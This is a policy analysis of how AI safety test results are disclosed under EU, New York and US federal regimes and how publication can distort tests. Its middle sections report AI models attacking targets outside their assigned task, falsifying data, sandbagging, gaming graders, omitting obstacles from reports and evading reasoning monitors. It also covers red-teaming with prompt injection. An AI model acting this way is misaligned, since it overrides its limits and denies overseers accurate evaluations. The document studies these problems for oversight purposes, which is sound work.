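The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant to only a few companies.

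A developer that signs the code writes a report on each model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In the report, the developer has to explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, how much margin for error it has allowed, and what could invalidate its reasoning. The report also describes the tests and their results, and includes samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If independent evaluators tested the model, the developer supplies their reports.

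The AI Office gets this report without redactions, unless a national security law requires the developer to remove something. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The office can accept it up to 15 business days late from a developer acting in good faith, but the developer must then provide an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead with the release.

The public gets a summary with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. The developer can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would make its safeguards less effective. The code calls for publication only as far as it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and exempts a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. Unlike California's rules on redactions, it doesn't require the developer to justify each omission to readers.

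So the EU relies more on its regulator than on the public to find faults in an assessment. An official who doubts a developer's conclusion about biological weapons can read some of the model's answers, while an outside biologist has only the summary.

The code's transparency chapter gives companies that build products on someone else's model a separate right to request technical documentation, which they should normally receive within 14 days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This documentation describes the model and does not replace the safety report.

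SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) said the AI Office could begin enforcing the Act's rules in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for models already on the market.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Descriptions of the law published in 2025 are therefore out of date.

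The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies to developers that make their models available in New York. It does not cover companies that only use another developer's model. Each frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A system card with the required information is enough. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that developers may redact it to protect trade secrets, among other reasons.

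Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the two laws still differ in a few important ways, including who the regulator is. New York is creating an office for this law inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office can write further rules, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* points out, so it might later require more detail than the law does. For now, a system card written for California should satisfy most of New York's requirements.

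| | Who sees the full assessment | What the public sees | What a developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | The developer; the state gets confidential summaries about internal use | Summaries of assessments and results, usually in a system card | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law; it must explain redactions |
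| **EU code** | The AI Office gets a full report on each model | A summary of results and safeguards, with some exceptions | From the public, details that would weaken safeguards and sensitive commercial information; from the AI Office, only what national security law requires |
| **New York, from 2027** | Probably the developer, as in California | A transparency report or system card | Trade secrets and other information on grounds similar to California's |

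### The federal testing framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of a federal framework. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mainly with models that are good at hacking. It tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring this ability and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed the threshold.

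The order also told agencies to design a voluntary process in which a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release.

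The government can share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require it to publish them. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

Officials finished the White House's AI model evaluation framework around 1 August and presented it to companies on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia attended the presentation, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only companies taking part would receive the details.

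The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported in June that officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian testing body, to stop publishing its assessments. The Standing is a small news site, but if its report is right, the public lost an existing source of information as well as being refused a new one.

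### The lawsuit over the framework

The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets people request government records. It sued on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what law authorised the process (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

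The government first handed over 132 pages. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and commentator who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, but on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

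Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
| A draft of the executive order, which the government cited as the record about its legal authority | 7 | Privileged government communications |
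| 28 messages telling AI developers which partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the same 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government said releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". It also said it had taken the partners' names from developers' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of early November.

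Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A hostile government could learn from a classified hacking test which attacks US officials worry about, and it could choose targets from the names of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model. But these reasons don't obviously apply to the rules of the process. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether a developer in the programme could share its model with foreign governments.

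The secrecy matters more if developers can't really refuse to take part. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that they can't. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Conner thinks other developers will conclude that they should cooperate too. He also worries that, without published criteria, an administration could secretly give early access to its political allies.

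Both events came before the framework was finished, so they don't show how it works in practice. The government may also have had good reasons for acting against Mythos, as Conner accepts. But he argues that if a standard determines what a company may do, the company and the public should be able to read it. This resembles the banks' case against the Fed's secret models.

The federal process doesn't replace a developer's duties under state law. A developer still has to summarise its own assessments for California, but it could probably leave out what federal testers found on national security grounds.

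### What a system card can leave out

Suppose Lab A is about to release a new model and has to report on whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Lab A's framework says it will add stronger safeguards if the model raises the average score of people without training by 30 points or more, out of 100, in an exercise where they plan how to obtain a dangerous pathogen. Lab A describes four tests in its system card:

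| Test and who ran it | Findings | Test tasks | Scoring methods and thresholds | Underlying evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exam on laboratory problems**, run by Lab A with questions from an outside company | In full: the model got 68% right and human experts 45% | Summarised: topics and number of questions | In full: share of correct answers, with no threshold | Left out |
| **Planning exercise**, run by a contractor for Lab A | Summarised: people using the model scored 15 points more than people using only the internet | Summarised: the aim of the exercise, but not the pathogen | Threshold in full; marking guide left out | Left out, including the number of participants |
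| **Questioning by biologists**, run by a government institute | Summarised: the biologists found no serious help | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| **Attempts to get past safeguards**, run by Lab A | In full: the safeguards blocked 99% of 2,000 harmful requests | Summarised: types of request | Summarised: what counts as a blocked request | Left out |

This invented card would probably satisfy SB 53, which requires summaries of the assessments and their results, but not the tasks or the evidence. Lab A might not have to say who ran each test. It has to report how much outside evaluators were involved, but it could do that by writing that outsiders took part in three of the four tests, without naming them or mentioning that it had paid one of them to run the planning exercise.

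A reader of the card can compare the 15-point gain with Lab A's threshold of 30, but can't tell how reliable the 15-point figure is. If individual scores typically vary by about 20 points and each group had 10 people, the margin of error would be roughly 18 points. The true gain could then be as high as 33, above the threshold. With 100 people in each group, the margin would be about 6 points, and Lab A could be fairly confident that the true gain was below the threshold.

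The test of the safeguards has a similar problem, because the percentage of requests blocked doesn't show how harmful the answers to the rest were. Blocking 99% of 2,000 requests means that 20 got through. Those 20 answers might contain nothing beyond a school biology textbook, or one of them might give usable instructions for growing a pathogen.

If Lab A had signed the EU code, its report to the AI Office would include samples of the model's answers and any report the government institute had written. Officials could ask about the 20 answers and the size of the trial. Readers of the public summary would still depend on what Lab A chose to include.

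Lab A has good reasons to keep some of this material private. A detailed plan for obtaining a pathogen could help an attacker, and published exam questions could end up in the training data of later models. Neither reason applies to the number of people in the planning exercise, which Lab A could add to its system card in a single line.

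## How publication can spoil an AI assessment

Publishing an AI test can make it less accurate, because the company that trains the model can prepare for it and the model can learn the test and its answers during training. Bank stress tests don't have the second problem, because a mortgage doesn't change in response to the Fed's documentation.

Secrecy helps keep test questions out of training data and dangerous details away from attackers, but it prevents only part of the damage. Even if nobody publishes anything about the test or the graders, models can often detect from the test itself that they are being tested, and they can learn during training what their graders reward.

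### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If a test and its answers are online, they may end up in a model's training data and the model may later answer from memory, a problem researchers call contamination.

OpenAI faced this problem in 2026 when it ran ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100%. Because of concerns about contamination, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on them than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had not simply memorised old attacks. But comparing the two models doesn't show how much memorisation helped Astra score 100% on the original test.

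The new version will also become outdated, because software makers announce flaws so that people can protect themselves. Once a later model has trained on reports about these 20 flaws, OpenAI will need to test with others.

Banks game stress tests to look safer, but contamination makes an AI model look more dangerous than it is when the test measures dangerous ability. The developer may then add safeguards the model doesn't need. When the test measures good behaviour, contamination makes the model look safer than it is. For example, if Lab A, the invented developer, published the 2,000 harmful requests from its test of safeguards, a later model could learn to refuse those requests but still answer the same questions when they are worded differently.

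### Comparing public and held-out scores

Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing a model's score on public questions with its score on held-out questions, which are hidden from developers and kept out of training data. Suppose Lab A's next model takes an exam on laboratory problems that has 200 public questions and 100 equally difficult held-out ones. It gets 180 of the public questions right (90%) and 72 of the held-out ones (72%), a gap of 18 percentage points.

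Some of that gap could be luck, since a different 100 held-out questions would have produced a slightly different score. The usual 95% interval for the gap is:

*18 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 100) = 18 ± 9.7 points*

The interval runs from about 8 to 28 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If the model did as well on the other public questions as it did on the held-out ones, it would need to have memorised about 129 of the 200 public answers to score 90%.

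A small held-out test would provide little evidence. If it had 20 questions and the model got 14 right, the gap would be 20 points, but the interval would run from just below zero to about 40 points.

The comparison also depends on the two sets being equally hard. Lab A could check this with an older model trained before the public questions appeared. If the older model scores 60% on both sets, they are probably about equally hard. If it scores 75% on the public questions and 57% on the others, the public ones are easier, and the new model's 18-point gap is no sign of contamination.

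Even a real gap doesn't show whether the model saw the questions by accident or Lab A trained it on similar ones to raise its score.

### Tuning a model to a known test

A developer that knows a test can train its model on similar tasks until the score improves. As with banks, such training is gaming only if the score improves without the risk falling. A model trained to resist thousands of attacks may well resist real attackers too.

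OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train its models and to test them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material such as web pages, up from 96.23%. That is a large improvement, but a model could learn to resist one attacker without becoming much safer against others. In a separate test of whether Astra would give harmful help, OpenAI therefore took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, and Astra still refused at high rates.

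Developers can also write tests after training has finished, as OpenAI did with two tests of whether a model accepts being blocked from doing something. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the obstacle in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI could not have trained Astra on those exact tests, but it could have trained Astra on the same general skill.

Tests by outsiders are a harder check. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked it. OpenAI said it had not designed training tasks to match this test, though its training did penalise cheating in general.

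The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, then wrote its own test of similar behaviour. Astra again faced difficult hacking problems, this time in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

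The difference between zero and 12% shows that a perfect score on a developer's own test may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in a slightly different situation. It doesn't prove that OpenAI had tuned Astra to its own test. The two tests set up the temptation differently, and Astra may have attacked in AISI's version because it thought the targets were fake.

Publication can tell a developer more about tests by outsiders such as AISI, but not about tests it wrote itself. Even a private report can give a developer something to tune its model to. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with some of its safeguards switched off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated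 version that refused every request in the test.

This is how outside testing should work. But SecureBio would need to test with new requests to find out whether OpenAI fixed a general weakness or only the model's response to that kind of request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout.

### Tuning to a threshold

A developer may also aim for a result just below a threshold. If a first trial of Lab A's planning exercise showed a gain of 32 points, above the threshold of 30, Lab A could repeat the exercise with less time for each participant, get a gain of 28 and publish only the second result.

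Lab A can do this whether or not the threshold is public, because it chose the threshold. Publishing the threshold makes the manipulation easier to suspect, because outsiders can notice if one model after another falls slightly below it.

OpenAI's recent decisions are some evidence against this worry. It rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability and strengthened its safeguards before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model the company had released above that threshold. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI with "admitting this rather than dodging". But OpenAI's willingness to cross its own thresholds is weak evidence of how other companies behave near theirs.

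### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, just as drivers slow down when they see a police car. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested, and told safety researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about the testing.

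OpenAI studies a broader pattern that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor it, and not only about the task. OpenAI found that metagaming increased in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, as well as in capability tests and games. Metagaming is harmless by itself, but a model has to do something like it before it can deliberately evade a monitor.

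Researchers usually measure awareness by looking for it in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, found these rates for GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage, at the second-highest reasoning setting | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
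| Apollo's tests, at the highest reasoning setting | 50.6% | – |

For the simulated tasks, OpenAI took 54,218 real coding requests from its own staff and had each model continue the work with simulated tools. The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model compared a real record with Astra's simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart). Even so, Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% for the models that had done the original work.

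OpenAI then checked whether awareness of being tested could explain Astra's good behaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer. So the awareness Astra wrote down does not explain its improvement. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and this check can't rule that out.

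Apollo was more cautious about its own results. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6.2 Astra

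The problem grew with the next model. In its November 2026 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The newer model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

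Mowshowitz sees the similar scores as a bad sign. He argues that if models are getting better at recognising tests, the tests are becoming more misleading, and a model that only matches its predecessor's score has probably become worse. He also expects later Astra models to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes its approach.

His argument assumes that models behave better in tests when they are aware of being tested. Apollo takes that possibility seriously, but OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra and found no sign that the awareness it could detect caused the improvement. The prediction about later models also extrapolates a trend from very few models. His doubt that equal scores mean equal safety is better supported, because a test becomes harder to interpret when more of the models taking it recognize it as a test.

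Awareness can distort tests of dangerous ability in the opposite direction. A model that recognises such a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to sandbag, could do so without being caught. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored slightly lower on some biology tests. Mowshowitz worried about sandbagging, although he said this was more a general worry than a reaction to those scores. SecureBio also found mixed changes in biological ability and no clear jump. Its agreement with OpenAI makes an error in one company's tests less likely, but a model that sandbagged on OpenAI's tests could have done the same on SecureBio's.

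### How much awareness comes from publication

AISI's hacking test is the best evidence that models can recognise a test without having read about it. AISI developed the test to evaluate Astra, so Astra is very unlikely to have seen it in training. Astra still often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. A company network with no ordinary traffic, or a puzzle that nobody could solve, can be enough to make a model suspect it is being tested.

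AISI couldn't tell how much these suspicions affected Astra's behavior. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their real surroundings as simulated and then gone beyond their instructions. So a model that says it is in a test may still be dangerous outside one.

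Publication could make it easier for models to recognize tests. A model trained on articles about targets planted in hacking tests might be quicker to suspect the next planted target. This is plausible, but the awareness rates for Astra can't confirm it because they mix what the model learned from published material with what it noticed during the test. Researchers could separate these effects by training two copies of a model, one with published descriptions of a test format and one without, and then giving both a new test in that format.

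If a model recognises a secret test, the result can be as hard to trust as if the test had leaked. OpenAI says that tests in which a model metagames "can be treated similarly to contaminated evals", meaning tests that were in the model's training data.

### Models that learn what the grader rewards

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model many tasks, a grader scores its attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a simple program. Its scores only approximate what the developer wants, so the model may learn to get high scores without doing the job well.

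The two motives usually produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. If a model is trying to satisfy its grader, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change.

If researchers change only a model's beliefs about its grader, they can't tell why its behavior changes. A model convinced that its grader prefers one style of computer code may adopt that style to please the grader, or because it assumes that users prefer it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught models that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, then observed whose preference the models followed.

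They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The models learned to do this through training itself, without any publication. The result comes from one run of one model, and normal safety training might have weakened the effect.

In August 2026, METR, an independent AI evaluator, reported that agents in an OpenAI security evaluation had tried to find out how it was scored.

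Publication can still give such a model information it lacks. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs by training them on made-up documents about the grader. A later model may train on a published marking guide, which is also a document about a grader. Suppose Lab A reveals that its grader counts any answer with a safety warning as safe. A model aiming for a high score could then pass by adding a warning to dangerous instructions.

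A single marking guide would probably affect a model much less than documents written specifically to change its beliefs, because the guide would be a tiny part of the training data. The model could learn from the guide what the grader rewards, but this would do little harm unless reinforcement learning had trained the model to seek high scores.

### Findings that help attackers

Publishing the results of a test can be dangerous even if the test is harmless. While GPT-6 Astra was working through the 20 browser flaws, it discovered two more that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. OpenAI announced this and began reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers. If it had published the full record of the attack, criminals could have copied the attack before anyone fixed the flaws.

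Waiting solves this problem for software, because the details lose most of their value to attackers once users install the fix. Waiting also worked for the weakness SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio reported it to OpenAI on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and published its summary on 2 December, about two weeks after the release. By then, readers could learn that the early version had rarely refused without being shown how to exploit the released version.

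Delaying publication is less useful for biology, because a working method for growing a pathogen can't be patched like software. Some transcripts may therefore never be safe to publish.

Publishing such a transcript could also distort later tests. If Lab A put its model's best plan from the planning exercise online, the people using only the internet would do better next time, so the measured gain from using the model would shrink. The next model would look less dangerous even though would-be attackers would have more help.

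General findings carry much less risk. OpenAI has stated that Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Attackers learn from this that the model is worth misusing, but not how to break into anything. The people who defend those systems also get a warning.

### What outsiders can check when a test is public

A strong argument for publication is that other people can repeat a public test and find its mistakes. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) complain that AI tests differ so much, and their designers explain so little, that nobody can properly compare the results. They want designers to explain what they did, how and why. They don't ask for total openness, but think even intelligence agencies and hospitals could share their general approaches and scenarios while protecting sensitive data and results.

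They followed their own advice by publishing summaries of 107 scenarios for testing AI in financial services and the steps they used to write the scenarios. These cover work such as call centre support and credit memos, so publishing them endangers nobody. Publishing a scenario about obtaining a pathogen could be dangerous, but its designers could still describe how they chose it and who reviewed it.

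A second group can use a description of the method to write new questions and see whether it gets similar results. This doesn't require publishing the original questions, so it avoids contamination. But outsiders can't find a faulty question without seeing it.

Faulty test questions can be common. MMLU is a public multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers have long used to compare models. Gema and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, including wrong answers in the answer key. They estimated that about 6.5% of all the exam's questions had errors. If a secret biology test had similar errors, a model could lose marks for correct answers and look less dangerous than it was, and only the test's owner could notice.

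Readers can also challenge what a developer concludes from its results. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and said Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside critics objected that the test with the planted hacking target was contrived and that Astra had often reasoned about how it would be graded. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to stress that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable. It also removed a chart it thought might confuse readers. Two weeks later, it corrected Astra's scores on a health test it had set up wrongly. OpenAI didn't say in its list of changes whether outsiders had prompted any of them, but readers could challenge the original claims only because the company had published them.

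Private testing can also find serious problems, as AISI and SecureBio did without first putting their questions online. But they depended on OpenAI for access, and Apollo's three days were too short for it to draw firm conclusions. Anyone can examine a published test for as long as they like, including people the developer would never have invited.

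## Which lessons carry over to AI and which do not

Several writers have compared bank stress tests with AI assessments. They mostly discuss who should run a test and what should follow from it, and say less about how much of it to publish.

### Existing comparisons

Judge wrote her 2025 study of bank stress tests for Microsoft, which asked experts in eight fields what their experience might teach people who test AI. In its overview of the eight studies, Microsoft wrote that aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants have to pass strict tests before anyone uses them, an approach that gives strong assurance but takes a lot of resources and adapts slowly. By contrast, it wrote, regulators in banking and cybersecurity may use tests more to learn about risk than to trigger enforcement.

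That describes Barr's proposal better than the current US stress test, which automatically sets a bank's capital requirement. Microsoft also develops AI, so it has a stake in whether AI tests trigger enforcement.

Microsoft wants AI tests to define clearly what they measure, follow common standards and produce results that people know how to interpret. Meeting these goals would require developers to explain their methods, but not to publish their test questions. Microsoft's experts also agreed that early design choices are hard to undo. This is a reason to be careful about publishing test questions, because nobody can take them back once they are online.

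Until October 2025, the Fed kept some details of its stress tests from banks, which seemed to support keeping the details of AI evaluations from developers. People who favour secrecy can no longer cite the Fed's example, but they may still be right about AI, because the Fed changed course partly for legal reasons.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) takes the comparison furthest. It proposes adapting six parts of Basel III, the international capital standards that bank regulators agreed on after the 2008 crisis, to models that developers use internally. Each model would get three scores, for how much damage it could do, how thoroughly people have tested it, and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. Worse scores would bring stricter controls, as riskier assets bring higher capital requirements for banks.

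The testing score adds up the following for every tester:

*Hours of testing × independence of the tester × access to the model*

Mehta's illustrative weights for access run from 1 for a tester who can examine the whole model to 0.2 for one who can only send it prompts. If a fully independent tester spends 1,000 hours sending prompts, those hours count as 200. A developer that published only the unweighted hours would make its testing look five times as thorough.

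Mehta acknowledges that borrowing ratios and buffers from banking could give false assurance if AI lacks the conditions that make them work.

### Developers mostly test themselves

Secrecy makes it harder for a bank to game the Fed's stress test. That benefit doesn't carry over to an AI lab that designs its own tests, grades the results and chooses what to report, because secrecy keeps the details only from outsiders. This is a reason for labs to disclose more, especially about their methods and evidence.

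Europe's stress tests are a better precedent for AI than the US ones. European banks make most of their own projections, much as AI developers do most of their own risk assessments, but supervisors challenge the projections and the European Banking Authority publishes detailed results.

AI developers face less scrutiny than banks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's policy at 90% for sharing results but only 50% for having third parties repeat its tests. Anthropic had promised to publish important materials, but the policy didn't require anyone outside the company to replicate the results.

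Outsiders may do more of the testing in future. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first share the results of their own tests, and that government institutes and other third parties gradually start running tests too. An institute that writes its own test would have the same reason to hide it from the developer as the Fed once had with banks.

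### AI has no common scale

Anyone can compare banks' results in the Fed's stress tests because each result is a capital ratio. But if one AI lab reports a 15-point gain on its planning exercise and another reports a score of 60% on a biology exam, nobody can tell which model is more dangerous.

An auditor of AI also has less to check results against. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so mistakes can show up as numbers that don't add up. Mehta points out that AI capability has no such accounting identity. Readers therefore learn less from an AI score alone than from a capital ratio alone, and developers need to publish more about how they produced the score.

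Without a natural scale, a single headline score is also easy to game. Mehta's damage score multiplies the computing power used in training by two fractions, one for the model's autonomy and one for how many people and systems it can affect. If a lab rates its model's autonomy at 0.4 instead of 0.8, the score halves even though the model is the same.

Banks have exploited similar freedom when using their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets. The latest Basel rules limit this with a floor of 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives $1 trillion and a bank's own models give $600 billion, the bank must use $725 billion. Mehta suggests that AI developers publish both their own score and one based on standard tables, so that outsiders can see the gap.

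### Bad results have no set consequence

A bank with a bad result has to hold more capital, which it can build by issuing shares or cutting dividends. An AI developer's own framework largely determines whether it responds to a bad result by adding safeguards, delaying the release or carrying on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal for compulsory federal testing before release. Even then, the testers couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the testers missed a deadline.

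The case for disclosure is stronger when a bad test result has few direct consequences for an AI lab. The lab then has less reason to game the test, and public criticism may be the main pressure on it to act. Customers, journalists and researchers need information about the results to apply that pressure.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that governments might in time use test results to decide which models a company may release. Developers would then gain much more from gaming the tests, so evaluators would have more reason to hide the questions. But developers could also argue, as the banks did, that a standard that binds them should be public. A regulator could largely meet both concerns by publishing its thresholds and keeping its questions private.

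Fear of a run is a weaker reason for secrecy in AI than in banking. A frightening result can make a bank fail by driving away its creditors, but Lab A's model doesn't become more dangerous when customers leave. Finding a remedy is the harder problem. If Lab A has let people download the model, it can't recall the copies, and Mehta notes that no central bank can intervene afterwards. Evaluators should therefore try to finish and publish their findings before release, when the developer can still fix the model or hold it back.

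Good results can also mislead. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks and other regulated companies could treat the new federal checkpoint as a seal of inspection. But the government has kept the framework secret, so most buyers wouldn't know what the seal meant. A bank choosing a model to help with loan applications would learn little from a classified test of hacking ability.

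### A model can learn from a published test

A published exam can change Lab A's next model if the questions end up in its training data, whereas a published stress test does not change a mortgage. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers wrote new school maths problems to match a well-known public set. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems than on the public ones.

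Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how a test question loses its value:

*Usefulness = match between the question's difficulty and the best models' ability × (1 − exposure)*

Exposure measures how predictable a question is to developers and models, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose a new question has a perfect match of 1 and an exposure of 0. If publication raises its exposure to 0.8, its usefulness falls from 1 to 0.2. If the question stays secret but models improve until its match is only 0.3, its usefulness still falls to 0.3.

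Secrecy therefore keeps a question useful for longer, but not forever. Replacing questions also gets more expensive, because fewer experts can write ones that challenge the best models. Esposito and Zhang conclude that publishing a test's procedure strengthens the test, but publishing its questions weakens it.

Their formula measures how well a question distinguishes between models, which isn't always the aim of a safety test. A question about making a weapon is no use for ranking models if they can all answer it, but it can still show that they all have a dangerous ability. The argument for hiding questions still holds for safety tests, and it also supports hiding detailed marking guides.

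### Some findings are dangerous to publish

AI evaluators sometimes have a stronger case for secrecy than the Fed does, because some transcripts could help an attacker. That is a reason to withhold those transcripts.

A developer that decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish could easily hide what is merely embarrassing as well, so someone independent needs to see what it removed.

### Publishing every result in a fixed format

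A regulator could require developers to publish all their results in the same format without revealing the test questions. Mehta's precedent is Basel's disclosure template, which standardises what banks report without telling them how to manage their risks. For the planning exercise, a form might ask Lab A for:

- the exact version of the model
- who ran the trial and who paid for it
- the number of participants and the margin of error
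- how much access the testers had
- how many times Lab A ran the trial

The number of trials matters because a developer can repeat a test until it gets a result it likes. Cruz and Aji cite research on a public ranking site where companies tested up to 27 private versions of a model before making the best-scoring one public. Suppose Lab A's model really produces a gain of 32 points, above the threshold of 30, and each trial has a standard error of 5 points. A single trial has about a 34% chance of showing a gain below the threshold. If Lab A runs five trials and reports only the lowest result, the chance rises to 88%.

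Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, want standard disclosures that insurers, auditors, buyers and investors can use. They value an AI investment this way:

*Risk-adjusted value = expected return − aversion to risk × variability of the return*

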